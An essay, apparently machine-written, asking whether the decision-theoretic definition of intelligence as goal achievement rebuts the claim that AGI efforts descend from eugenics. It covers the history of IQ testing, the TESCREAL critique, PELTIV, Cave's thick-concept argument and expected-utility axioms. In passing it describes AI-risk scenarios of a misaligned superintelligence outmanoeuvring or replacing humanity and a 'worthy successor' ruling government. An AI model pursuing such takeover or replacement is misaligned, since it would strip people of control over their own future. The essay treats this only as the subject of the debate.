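# Does a non-psychometric origin answer the eugenics critique of artificial general intelligence?

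## Eugenics, intelligence testing and AGI: the background to the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hoped-for or feared AI system that could do a very wide range of tasks at or above human level. Several large companies are trying to build one. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, charge that this effort carries on the work of eugenics, the project of improving a human population by controlling who reproduces or which traits pass to the next generation. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their 2024 paper from the research institute that Gebru founded, they trace the values behind much of the AGI effort to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. (TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping ideologies that they see behind the race to AGI.)

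One defence against the eugenics critique is that people who argue that AI could be dangerous use "intelligence" to mean success in achieving goals, whatever the goals are, rather than what an IQ test measures. According to this defence, they took the idea from decision theory, the mathematical study of how an agent should choose, and no part of it came from the psychologists who ranked people for eugenic ends.

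The dispute continues. Ozy Brennan, a critic of the acronym, asks in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* whether the label is informative, while Quinn (2026), in *Disabling Intelligences*, welcomes a new book on the legacies of eugenics in AI as a much-needed reality check. Both the charge and the defence rely on historical claims, so this section first reviews some of that history.

### Eugenics and the first intelligence tests

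The English scientist Francis Galton published *Hereditary Genius* in 1869. The DNA Learning Center's *Francis Galton, about 1865* describes how he took names from biographical dictionaries and from the alumni records of Oxford and Cambridge, drew up pedigrees of leading English families, and concluded that superior ability was inherited. His method could not separate heredity from social advantage, since eminent fathers also give their sons money and schooling. Galton nonetheless wrote, in a passage reprinted in Popular Science Monthly's *Francis Galton*, that each generation has "enormous power over the natural gifts of those that follow" and a duty to use it well.

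Francis Galton named the programme "eugenics" in *Inquiries into Human Faculty* in 1883, as he later recalled in *Essays in Eugenics*. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the 1883 book defined eugenics as the science of improving stock, which would help "the more suitable races or strains of blood" to prevail over the less suitable.

Galton also tried to measure intelligence, but failed. He believed that it depended on the sharpness of the senses, so the laboratory he set up in 1888 recorded measures such as eyesight, hearing and breathing capacity. American researchers then compared such measures with students' grades, found no relationship, and had largely given up on the approach by 1901 (Minton, 1998). Eugenics therefore had a name and a programme some twenty years before anyone had a workable intelligence test.

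That test came from Paris, where it had a different purpose. In 1904 the French minister of public instruction appointed the psychologist Alfred Binet to a commission on schoolchildren who could not keep up. With the physician Théodore Simon, Binet assembled thirty short tasks in rough order of difficulty. In the easiest, the examiner moved a lighted match to see whether the child's eyes followed it. In the hardest, the child had to explain the difference between abstract words such as boredom and weariness. Binet most wanted to assess judgment, which he also called the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances.

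Binet set limits on how the scale should be used and interpreted. Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, told examiners to study only the child's present condition, to offer no prognosis, and to leave open whether the backwardness was inborn or curable. He wrote that the scale "does not permit the measure of the intelligence", because intellectual qualities cannot be laid end to end like lengths. He did, however, rank children, in order to decide who needed special teaching. He called the result a hierarchy among intelligences, and said that it would show whether one person stood above another and by how many degrees. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, says instead that the test was not designed for fine gradations or rankings.

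In 1916 Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford, published the Stanford-Binet, a revised and expanded version of Binet's test that covered the whole range of ability. It reported scores as an intelligence quotient, or IQ, which was originally a child's "mental age" divided by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A six-year-old who performed like an average eight-year-old would score 133. Terman believed the tests measured innate ability, whereas Binet had thought that intelligence could improve within limits and had devised exercises to improve it. In *The Uses of Intelligence Tests* (1916), Terman predicted that testing would bring tens of thousands of "high-grade defectives" under the surveillance of society and eventually result in "curtailing the reproduction of feeble-mindedness" (the period's term for mild intellectual disability). He also predicted in the same book that experiments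 would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence".

Terman was not alone in using for eugenics a tool that Binet had built for schools. By the mid-1930s, more than thirty US states had adopted compulsory sterilisation laws. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, about 70% of the traits named in such laws in the United States and Canada concerned cognitive ability or mental health, and from the 1920s officials widely used intelligence tests to identify children as candidates for sterilisation. The earliest laws, such as Indiana's of 1907, predate the Stanford-Binet, so the tests did not create the policy, but they gave officials a seemingly objective way to apply it.

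The First World War made intelligence testing a mass practice. In 1917 a committee under Robert Yerkes, then president of the American Psychological Association, devised group tests for the US Army, drawing on one that Terman's student Arthur Otis had written. Examiners tested about 1.75 million men and used the results to recommend job placements or discharge, according to Minton (1998). Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist, then used the army data in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923). He ranked what he called the Nordic group highest in intelligence and Black Americans lowest, with southern and central Europeans in between.

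Critics soon pointed out that the army tests penalised recent immigrants and men with little schooling. By 1930 the testers most closely tied to the racial claims had recanted, including Brigham, who admitted that his whole analysis of inherited racial difference was baseless. According to Cave, the work had by then already helped the eugenics movement, racial segregation and the drive for stricter immigration laws. The psychologist Arthur Jensen revived the hereditarian explanation of group differences in 1969, *The Bell Curve* did so again in 1994, and it is still disputed.

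### The g factor

IQ is one person's score on a test. The critics of AGI also have in mind a more abstract idea, the general factor or *g*. The English psychologist Charles Spearman introduced it in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), a year before Binet's test appeared. The study compared the school results of boys at a preparatory school with their musical talent and their ability to tell apart two nearly identical musical notes, which seem to have little to do with schoolwork. The figures below come from the 22 boys who took music lessons. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

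| School subject | Correlation with pitch discrimination | Correlation with musical talent |
|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.45 | 0.51 |

All the correlations are positive, so boys who did well at one thing tended to do well at the others. The subjects also fall in the same order in both columns, except for a tie at the bottom of the right-hand one. More surprisingly, musical talent correlated less with pitch discrimination (0.40) than with mathematics. Spearman concluded that all these activities draw on one common function to different degrees, and that anything else each activity involves is specific to it.

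In modern notation, if the tests share only one factor and test *i* depends on it with strength *a*ᵢ, the correlation between tests *i* and *j* should be *a*ᵢ × *a*ⱼ. Dividing the left column by the right should then give the same answer in every row, because the strength for that row's subject cancels out. The actual ratios are 1.05, 1.14, 1.06 and 0.88. These are roughly equal, but with 22 boys a correlation near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.16, so the table could hardly have ruled out a single factor.

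Later researchers found the same positive correlations in far larger samples, but this does not explain them. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reviews a long-standing criticism of factor analysis, the family of methods that grew out of Spearman's work. According to this criticism, factor analysis can show that a common cause would fit the data, but it cannot exclude other causal structures that would fit equally well. A cautious psychologist can therefore use *g* as shorthand for the correlations without claiming that a single thing in the mind causes them. Spearman himself left the nature of the common function for later study. On either reading, *g* comes from differences across a group of test-takers, so nobody could extract it from one mind studied alone.

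### What AGI means

The ambition to match human intelligence in a machine goes back at least to the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The term "AGI" is much newer and has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI work, has proposed a test for a related idea, "artificial capable intelligence", based on whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to walk into an average American home and make coffee.

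These are different demands, since a program that made a million dollars by trading might be useless in a kitchen. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who collected these examples, find that definitions differ on whether physical tasks count, and on whether a machine must work in a humanlike way or need only get humanlike results. They treat such choices as judgments about what is worth building, which no measurement can settle. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) is harsher, saying that talk of AGI has left the field stuck in controversy when it might have helped researchers agree on goals. According to *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026), definitions of AGI still tend to share the assumption that intelligence is a property of the system itself, whatever its surroundings.

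Because people define AGI differently, the concept may not have a single origin to expose or defend. A definition based on paid work could have a quite different history from one based on mental abilities.

### Why AI risk arguments need a notion of capability

The defence from decision theory comes from people who worry about AGI, who are only part of the AGI world. They argue that a highly capable AI with the wrong goals could disempower or kill humanity. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, drew the policy conclusion in a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some versions of the argument add an intelligence explosion, which Torres describes in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*. In this scenario, a sufficiently intelligent system begins to improve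 itself and is soon as far above people as people are above cockroaches. Torres is describing other people's view, and treats AGI's optimists and "doomers" as one movement whose members differ mainly over how likely the catastrophe is.

A system needs more than wrong goals to cause a catastrophe. A thermostat stuck at thirty degrees has, loosely speaking, the wrong goal, but it does little harm beyond raising the heating bill. The argument for catastrophe therefore also needs a premise about how much the system can bring about, including when people are trying to stop it. Writers on AI risk usually call that capacity "intelligence", which raises the question of where their idea of intelligence comes from.

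### Two objections

Critics of AGI make two objections that are easy to confuse. The objection from origin is that the AGI concept is tainted because it descends from eugenic intelligence testing. The objection from use is that the concept ranks minds the way eugenics did, whatever its origin.

Either could be right while the other is wrong, and the history above has a case of each kind. Galton and his student Karl Pearson, both eugenicists, developed correlation while studying human heredity, yet a doctor who correlates smoking with lung disease is not sorting people by worth. Binet's scale had a comparatively clean origin as a means of finding children who needed extra teaching, but within about a decade Terman was recommending its descendant as a way to control who had children.

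The two objections also call for different evidence. The objection from origin depends on who took which idea from whom. To test the objection from use, one has to look at what companies, funders and researchers do with the concept now, and at what happens to people ranked low. Cave, for instance, sets aside what intelligence is and asks what people have used the concept for.

The defence from decision theory concerns where the AI risk argument got its idea of intelligence, so it directly answers only the objection from origin. If the idea came from somewhere other than intelligence testing, the critics lose a premise, and the objection from use remains. The defence might still help indirectly, since a definition based on success at goals could produce different rankings from one based on test performance. But that would take a separate argument about whether calling one mind more capable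 than another implies anything about what either is worth or which of them should rule.

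## What the critics argue, and the evidence they give

Gebru and Torres published their full case in *First Monday* in April 2024. Their thesis is about why people want AGI, whereas the defence from decision theory is about what some of those people mean by "intelligence", so both could be true.

Eugenics was Gebru's main interest from the start. In a 2023 conversation with Torres that Truthdig transcribed, she said she had long been irritated by how effective altruists talked. Their movement uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. She had expected any connection with eugenics to be subtle, and was surprised to find "a direct link" while working on the paper.

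### The argument in six premises

Set out as a list, the argument runs like this:

1. Eugenics has had two waves. The first tried to change a population over generations by influencing who had children. The second seeks the same improvement through technology, which could work within one generation.
2. Transhumanism, the project of using technology to take humanity beyond its present limits, links the two waves. Eugenicists of the first wave developed it, and its modern followers took up the methods of the second.
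3. The other movements in the TESCREAL bundle grew out of transhumanism or overlap with it, and the same people and funders turn up across them.
4. The discriminatory attitudes of the first wave are still widespread in these movements.
5. Their preoccupation with IQ also comes from the first wave.
6. These movements drive the race to AGI, because they see AGI as the way to a utopia of superior beings.

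If all six are true, the values behind much of the AGI effort descend from eugenics.

The historical link to eugenics through transhumanism is solid. Globaia, which has published a simplified guide to the paper, identifies the biologist Julian Huxley as the main figure. Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, writing that the human species can "transcend itself", and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres went further in the Truthdig conversation, saying that people "uncontroversially" regard transhumanism as a version of eugenics. This version is usually called liberal eugenics because individuals, rather than the state, choose the changes.

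Whether that label fits depends on the technology, so the premise is strong for genetic selection but weak for life extension. Brennan describes transhumanism as the belief that we should develop technologies to give people anything from very long lives to echolocation. An adult who acquires echolocation doesn't control anyone's reproduction or pass the ability on to children. Parents who choose an embryo for its expected intelligence come much closer to what Galton wanted, even if no official forces them to. Torres believes that liberal eugenics would restrict freedom in practice, but did not give the argument in that conversation.

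The overlap in people is also well documented. Torres said that the acronym arose because describing one person's connections took up too much of the paper. His example was Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and wrote *Superintelligence*. Bostrom is a transhumanist who took part in Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, in the 1990s. He later helped found longtermism, which holds that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru's example was Ben Goertzel, co-author of the first book on AGI, who wrote of creating "transhuman AGI".

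According to Gebru, the same is true of funding: Elon Musk and Peter Thiel funded DeepMind, and Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who was later convicted of fraud, supplied most of Anthropic's early money. Gebru also counted the founders of DeepMind, "especially Shane Legg", as part of the bundle. Legg co-wrote one of the best-known formal definitions of intelligence as success in achieving goals, so at least one version of that definition comes from inside the community that Gebru and Torres describe. This does not show that the idea originated there, since Legg could have taken it from another field, such as economics.

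Torres explained the final premise, about utopia, by comparing two populations. By one estimate, 10⁵⁸ people, most of them digital, could live in the accessible universe. About 1.3 billion people live in multidimensional poverty today. If every life counts equally, today's poor are a negligible share of the total, and whatever makes the vast future possible takes priority over almost everything else. Many longtermists think AGI would make that future possible.

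This explains why someone might care so much about AGI, but wanting more people, or happier ones, is not in itself eugenics. The eugenic part of the premise is that the future should belong to *superior* beings, an idea Torres concentrated on in later writing.

### The evidence from conduct

The premises about attitudes and IQ depend on what particular people wrote and did. The oldest evidence comes from the Extropians' mailing list. Globaia reports that Gebru and Torres cite 1996 messages in which leading figures ranked races by "intelligence". Other members worried that the media would brand transhumanists as racists and neo-eugenicists, so some of them saw the resemblance to eugenics at the time.

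The best-known message is an email Bostrom sent to the list in 1996. In it he used a racial slur and asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people, defending the assertion by appealing to average IQ. In January 2023 he published an apology in which he repudiated the email and called it disgusting. He also wrote that he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term. He did not reject the idea that genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, but left that question for others to debate.

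Gebru and Torres also point to Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. The paper lists "dysgenic pressures" along with nuclear war and a takeover by superintelligence. Dysgenic pressure is the supposed decline in a population's ability when less intelligent people have more children, which Terman feared in 1916. Bostrom included the idea but did not rate the danger highly. He noted that IQ scores had been rising for decades, and he expected other developments to overtake such a slow process.

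As further evidence, Torres told Truthdig that several leading longtermists had approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, and Gebru added that effective altruists outside longtermism had done so too. How much this proves depends on what they cited him for, since Murray has also written about welfare policy, and a person can agree with him about that while rejecting his views on race.

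In an interview published by Jacobin (2025) and reposted by ZNetwork, Torres claimed more broadly that many people in the movement are "IQ realists", who believe that IQ measures something real and important about the mind. Torres also said that leading eugenicists developed IQ tests to confirm white superiority. This overstates the history, since it is roughly fair to Terman but not to Binet. IQ realism is also not eugenic in itself, because a doctor who uses IQ scores to measure the harm that lead poisoning does to children must also believe that the scores measure something real.

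The most telling evidence concerns the Centre for Effective Altruism, which, according to Globaia, tested a metric for scoring people partly by IQ. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described the metric in 2023. It was called PELTIV, short for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". A candidate could earn points only for an IQ above 120 and would lose points for an IQ of 100. The scheme gave low value to people working on poverty or climate change and the highest to those working on AI.

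IQ tests are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so only about 9% of people score above 120. In the same interview, Torres cited the statistician Nassim Taleb, who accepts that IQ tests can identify people with very low scores but thinks scores above the average mean almost nothing. Many psychologists would disagree with Taleb, but if he is right, PELTIV awarded its points in a range where scores carry almost no information.

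Anuja Jaiswal, who summarised the DAIR paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, quotes its claim that the attitudes of first-wave eugenics are "pervasive within the TESCREAL community". Torres, though, described their own first article on the subject as a catalogue of some of the more egregious instances. Such a catalogue can prove that the instances exist, and may show a good deal about the movement's direction if the people in it are leaders, but it can't show how common the views are. That would require comparing a random sample of the community's posts with a sample from, say, academic philosophers or software engineers. The methods Jaiswal lists (the study of writings by leading figures, investigative reporting on money and connections, and histories of eugenics) don't measure how common the views are either.

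### A case against a community or against a definition?

Apart from PELTIV, all this evidence concerns IQ, race or heredity. The goal-achievement definition mentions none of these, and anyone can adopt it without sharing its proposers' opinions. If all the charges about the mailing list are correct, they count against the people who wrote the messages and a community that kept treating some of them as leaders, but under the definition a chess program would still rank above a novice at winning chess games.

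The evidence can also bear on the definition less directly, because people may profess one idea of intelligence and use another when they rank actual human beings. Bostrom's email is an example of such ranking, since he relied on IQ when he wanted to call a group of people stupid. But he wrote it years before *Superintelligence*, so it cannot show what he later meant by "intelligence".

PELTIV is better evidence, because "instrumental value" is itself a goal-based idea. The metric estimated how much a person would contribute to an end that effective altruists cared about, and IQ was one of the inputs. Suppose two people apply for the same programme. One has an IQ of 100 and has run a successful charity, and the other has an IQ of 135 and has not yet achieved anything. The first has the better record of achieving goals, but loses points on the IQ component of PELTIV, while the second gains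 them. The Centre's staff evidently found a test score a natural proxy for future effectiveness, and a definition that leaves out IQ doesn't prevent people from using it that way.

A defender can fairly answer that the fault lies in using IQ as a stand-in. The goal-achievement definition doesn't require an organisation to use IQ, and the example suggests that the definition gives a reason to object to it. Employers and scholarship committees also rank applicants, but a low score usually leads only to rejection, whereas eugenicists could have a low scorer sterilised. PELTIV is uncomfortable because it put a number on a person's value to the long-term future, which is a far more general judgement than whether someone can do a job.

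### Brennan's reply and the critics' answer

Brennan objects that Torres treats "everyone who believes one of these ideas" as a believer in all the others. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan also distinguishes people's beliefs from the assumptions behind their conversations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Rationalist community, wants AI research to stop because he expects it to kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. They disagree about almost everything, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will help determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem very similar to a medieval peasant. On this view, the acronym is a useful name for the assumptions these people share, but it misleads readers if it implies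 that they share a creed.

Brennan does not discuss eugenics or IQ, but the reply applies to both. The racist views of some Extropians, and the overlap between Extropians and effective altruists, do not show what a given effective altruist thinks of race. Two groups can each overlap with a third and have no members in common. The evidence from conduct therefore applies only to the people who engaged in it and to those who knew of it and did not mind.

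Gebru and Torres have a good answer, because they never needed the stronger claim that everyone building AGI shares these ideologies. Jaiswal quotes their acknowledgement that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews". They claim that the ideologies drive the race, and a company can follow its founders' and funders' vision even if most of its engineers have never heard of cosmism. The shared offices, conferences and donors support this, and Brennan concedes the shared assumptions. Torres adds that Andreessen, a powerful investor, called himself a "TESCREALIST" in his Twitter bio, though he may have been joking.

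But the answer makes the charge harder to prove. If the claim is about founders and funders, the critics have to show that these people acted on eugenic values rather than from greed or rivalry. Gebru's own account of Musk suggests rivalry. She told Truthdig that he warns of an apocalypse whenever he cannot control a company trying to build AGI, as when Google bought DeepMind and again when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. Someone with no interest in transhumanism could behave the same way.

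### Digital eugenics

Torres's writing from 2025 relies much less on IQ. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) uses "digital eugenics" to mean the kind of transhumanism that would do away with biology, either by uploading human minds to computers or by creating separate AIs to take our place. Twentieth-century eugenicists wanted some groups of humans to dominate others, but Torres argues that digital eugenicists want a new kind of being to replace all of us.

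The clearest example is Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who held a symposium called "Worthy Successor" in San Francisco in June 2025. He says founders of AI companies and researchers from the leading Western laboratories attended. Faggella defines a worthy successor as a posthuman intelligence "so capable and morally valuable" that one would gladly let it control the government. The objection from use applies to his view because he wants such a being and draws a conclusion about who should rule. It would apply even if IQ tests had never been invented.

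In the Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres attacks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a halt to the race towards superintelligence. Torres argues that the two do not mind our species ending as long as the right posthumans succeed it, and cites remarks Yudkowsky made outside the book. Yudkowsky said he had no objection to "being replaced by a better organism", only to a replacement that was not better. He also said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that "still care about each other" and are aware and having fun, though he added that we do not face that choice.

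In these remarks Yudkowsky does rank beings by worth, but he judges worth by whether they care for one another and enjoy life, not by their ability. He fears an AI that is supremely good at achieving its goals but has nothing of value in it, so on his view the most capable being could also have the least worth. The quotation supports Torres's charge that Yudkowsky puts the survival of our species second, but it counts against the idea that he ranks minds by their success at goals.

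In a more damaging remark, Yudkowsky wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children once "transhuman" ones were possible, and compared doing so to deliberately having a severely disabled child. He presented this as a question, but it concerns which children ought to be born, and he framed it in terms of whether people would have "brain upgrades". That is close to eugenics in the old sense. The defence from decision theory does not answer it, because the remark does not depend on any definition of intelligence.

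Torres (2025) also discusses the subject in an academic journal article, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. In a reply, *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) agrees that human extinction is a relevant subject but warns about the way Torres argues.

Others continue to make the racial part of the charge. In Black Agenda Report's *Exorcising AI* (2026), Anthony Karefa Rogers-Wright uses a documentary by Valerie Veatch to connect AI with white supremacy. Gebru also makes objections that do not depend on a historical link to eugenics. *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026) presents her as a critic of the environmental damage done by data centres and of the behaviour of technology executives.

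### Intelligence as a thick concept

In a 2020 paper, the Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave calls intelligence a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" is a standard example. Calling a man cruel means saying that he willingly causes suffering and also condemning him, and listeners hear the blame even if the speaker intends none. Similarly, calling a woman intelligent both describes her abilities and praises her. Cave argues that over the centuries this praise has often also suggested that the more intelligent are entitled to rule.

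Cave traces the suggestion back to ancient Greece. Plato proposed that philosophers should govern, then a radical idea. Aristotle, a generation later, used differences in reason to justify the existing hierarchy of masters over slaves, men over women and humans over animals. For most of the next two thousand years, according to Cave, Christian Europe valued piety above mental ability, and kings claimed to rule by divine right or inheritance. The older argument revived from the seventeenth century onward, when republicans wanted to replace hereditary rulers with what Thomas Jefferson called a "natural aristocracy", and colonial powers wanted a justification for conquest. Attempts to prove the hierarchy by measuring skulls had failed by the middle of the nineteenth century. Galton's work followed, and eventually intelligence tests.

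This history raises a problem for the defence from decision theory that Gebru and Torres's history does not. If the link between intellect and the right to rule is more than two thousand years older than the IQ test, a concept could carry that link without drawing on psychometrics at all. Evidence that AI risk writers took nothing from Spearman or Terman would therefore not rule out that they were influenced by Aristotle.

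Cave then looks for the old associations in talk about AI. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence", and about 8,000 people signed an open letter that repeated the claim. Cave thinks this is false. Even Galton believed that achievement also took zeal and hard work, and the psychologist Ian Deary writes that intelligence tests leave out creativity, wisdom, leadership and much else that we value. Cave allows that the claim might be true if one defined "intelligence" widely enough to include every human talent.

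The goal-achievement definition counts charm, patience and a talent for organising people as intelligence if they help an agent get what it wants. On that reading, the scientists' claim is nearly a truism, because it amounts to saying that people built civilisation by being good at doing things. But defining a thick concept at the outset doesn't make readers forget its usual meaning. Most would think of the quality that schools reward and IQ tests measure, and would come away believing that it produced everything worth having.

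Cave also offers evidence that beliefs about intelligence do harm now. A 2015 study by Sarah-Jane Leslie and colleagues found fewer women and African Americans in academic fields whose members think success takes brilliance, and computer science is one of these fields. A 2010 study by Emilio Castilla and Stephen Benard found that managers in organisations that presented themselves as meritocratic favoured men over women who had performed equally well. Both studies are about how people judge other people. Cave hypothesises that grand claims about intelligence from leading AI researchers will make such exclusion worse. One could test this by giving managers different accounts of machine intelligence and seeing whether their hiring decisions changed.

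Cave draws modest conclusions. He writes that the history "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise", takes no position on whether the science of general intelligence is sound, and calls the idea of abandoning the word "quixotic". The psychologist Kathryn Paige Harden (2021) makes a compatible argument that people deliberately created and spread the habit of seeing IQ as a hierarchy of superior and inferior persons. She quotes the historian Daniel Kevles, who wrote that eugenicists identified human worth with the qualities "they presumed themselves to possess". If people added this ranking to the tests, they can reject it and keep the measurement, but they can also add the same ranking to a measure that has nothing to do with tests.

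### Who objects to ranking minds by success at goals

The critics seldom say outright that ranking minds by how well they achieve goals repeats the eugenic hierarchy, but Cave's account implies that it could. He counts a concept as related to intelligence if it refers to higher mental faculties and comes in degrees. Defining intelligence as success at achieving goals only partly fits this description. Success comes in degrees, but it does not require higher mental faculties, since an ant colony can also succeed at something. Still, people who use this definition call what it describes "intelligence", and Cave is worried about that word.

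The writer David Z. Morris comes closer to stating the objection. He reads Gebru and Torres as tracing the TESCREAL ideologies to eugenics, and particularly to its attempts to define intelligence "instrumentally". The word has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Intelligence can be defined instrumentally, as whatever helps an agent reach its ends. Morris's moral objection, which he connects with Kant and Christianity, is to treating people instrumentally, as tools for someone else's ends. Defining intelligence this way does not commit anyone to treating people as tools, although PELTIV shows how easily the two can go together.

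In *Techno-optimism as digital eugenics*, Benjamin Riley (2024) applied the eugenic label to Dario Amodei's vision of "powerful AI". Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had described a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can act on its own over the internet, and can run as millions of copies. This list of capabilities mentions neither IQ nor heredity, so the label fits only if the eugenics lies in what Amodei hopes such a system will do to human beings or in the place he gives them beside it.

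AI risk writers use "optimization power" as a technical measure of how far an agent pushes events towards what it prefers, but Torres's own objections are not about this measure. When Torres spoke to Truthdig about people who want to "optimize", Torres was referring to Rationalists trying to improve their own reasoning. Gebru complained about "utilitarian maximizing", which means producing as much value as possible and does not involve ranking minds.

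Two remarks from Torres's 2025 interview do bear on the goal-achievement definition. In one, Torres compared intelligence to skill. If someone says a friend is "really skilled", we want to know at what, since a good cook may be a terrible carpenter. Similarly, an agent may be good at achieving some goals and poor at achieving others. This is a serious objection to putting all minds on a single scale, but it concerns the scale's accuracy and would apply equally to rankings of things other than minds, such as appliances.

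The other remark is about decision theory. According to Torres, Rationalists teach that people who master it gain direct access to truths about what the future ought to look like, and so do not need anyone else's opinion. If that is right, a self-selected group in Silicon Valley is using decision theory to justify a claim to rule, as Cave says people have used intelligence since Aristotle. The defence could then establish that the idea of intelligence came from decision theory and still face a charge of elitism. But decision theory does not support such a claim to rule, because it is a theory of how to choose given what one already values, not of what to value. Anyone who infers from their skill at expected-value calculations that they should decide humanity's future has added a premise that the theory does not contain.

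Torres also ranks minds by ability when arguing that superintelligence is dangerous. In the 2025 Truthdig essay, Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone, and describes it as a system able to "genuinely outmaneuver us in every important way". This description compares minds, or at least systems, and ranks humans lower. Torres does not think such a machine would be worth more than humans, and wants a permanent ban on building it.

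## How intelligence is defined as the achievement of goals

Writers on AI risk use "intelligence" to mean an agent's ability to bring about whatever outcomes it aims at. An agent here is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a robot or a company. Outmanoeuvring people, or getting what you want while they try to stop you, is a narrower form of this ability.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the idea back to Aristotle, who wrote that people deliberate about means and take the end for granted. In the seventeenth century the theologian Antoine Arnauld accounted for uncertainty by proposing that people should maximise expected value, the average of the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli measured value by utility instead of money, meaning how much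 an outcome is worth to the person who gets it. A hundred pounds has more utility for a beggar than for a banker. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions that a person's preferences must meet for the person to be described as maximising expected utility.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about choices between lotteries, which here means any options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four conditions, or axioms, that a person's preferences must satisfy:

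- Completeness: given any two lotteries, you prefer one of them or are indifferent.
- Transitivity: if you like B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then you like C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in your ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to you as B.
- Independence: if you like B at least as much as A, you still do when each comes with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

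The usual argument for transitivity is that people who break it can lose money for nothing. Suppose Carla prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. She starts with A, swaps it for B, swaps B for C, and then pays a pound to swap C for A. She wanted to make each swap, but she ends up with A again and a pound less.

Independence is more controversial. In the 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices like this one. Most people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a lottery with a 66% chance of $2,400, a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people would rather have a 33% chance of $2,500 than a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both sides, so by independence the preference should not flip. Many people whose preference flips don't feel irrational, and decision theorists still disagree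 about whether they are.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that you can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that you always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility, if and only if your preferences satisfy all four axioms. You can find these numbers by comparing outcomes with gambles. Suppose you like Amsterdam least as a holiday, Bangkok more and Cardiff most, and you are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok must be 3/4. Only the relative spacing of the numbers is meaningful, so you could equally well set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, which would put Bangkok at 4.

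The axioms restrict the pattern of your preferences but not their content. Suppose a council is about to decide whether to build a road, and two residents, Ana and Ben, are each considering whether to speak in favour of it. Each thinks the road has a 60% chance if they speak and a 40% chance if they stay at home. Ana wants the road, so her utility is 1 if the council builds it and 0 if not. Ben opposes it, so his utilities are the reverse. Speaking gives Ana an expected utility of 0.6, against 0.4 for staying at home. For Ben, the figures are 0.4 and 0.6. Ana speaks and Ben stays at home, and neither has made a mistake. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) write that decision theory "does not question preferences", even those that observers find unethical.

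The theorem takes the probabilities as given, but in real life people have to estimate them, as a mountaineer does with the weather when deciding whether to try for a summit. In 1954 Leonard Savage, following an earlier sketch by Frank Ramsey, used a longer list of axioms to derive both a utility function and a set of probabilities from someone's preferences. His result treats a coherent agent's beliefs, represented by the probabilities, as separate from its desires, represented by the utility function.

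### Rational agents in AI

Some early AI researchers tried to imitate human thinking. According to Russell, the field settled on rationality instead, and judged a machine's intelligence by how well its behaviour could be expected to achieve its goals. In their textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995, *Intelligent Agents*) give a more exact definition. An ideal rational agent does whatever it should expect to maximise its performance measure, given everything it has perceived and whatever knowledge its designers built in.

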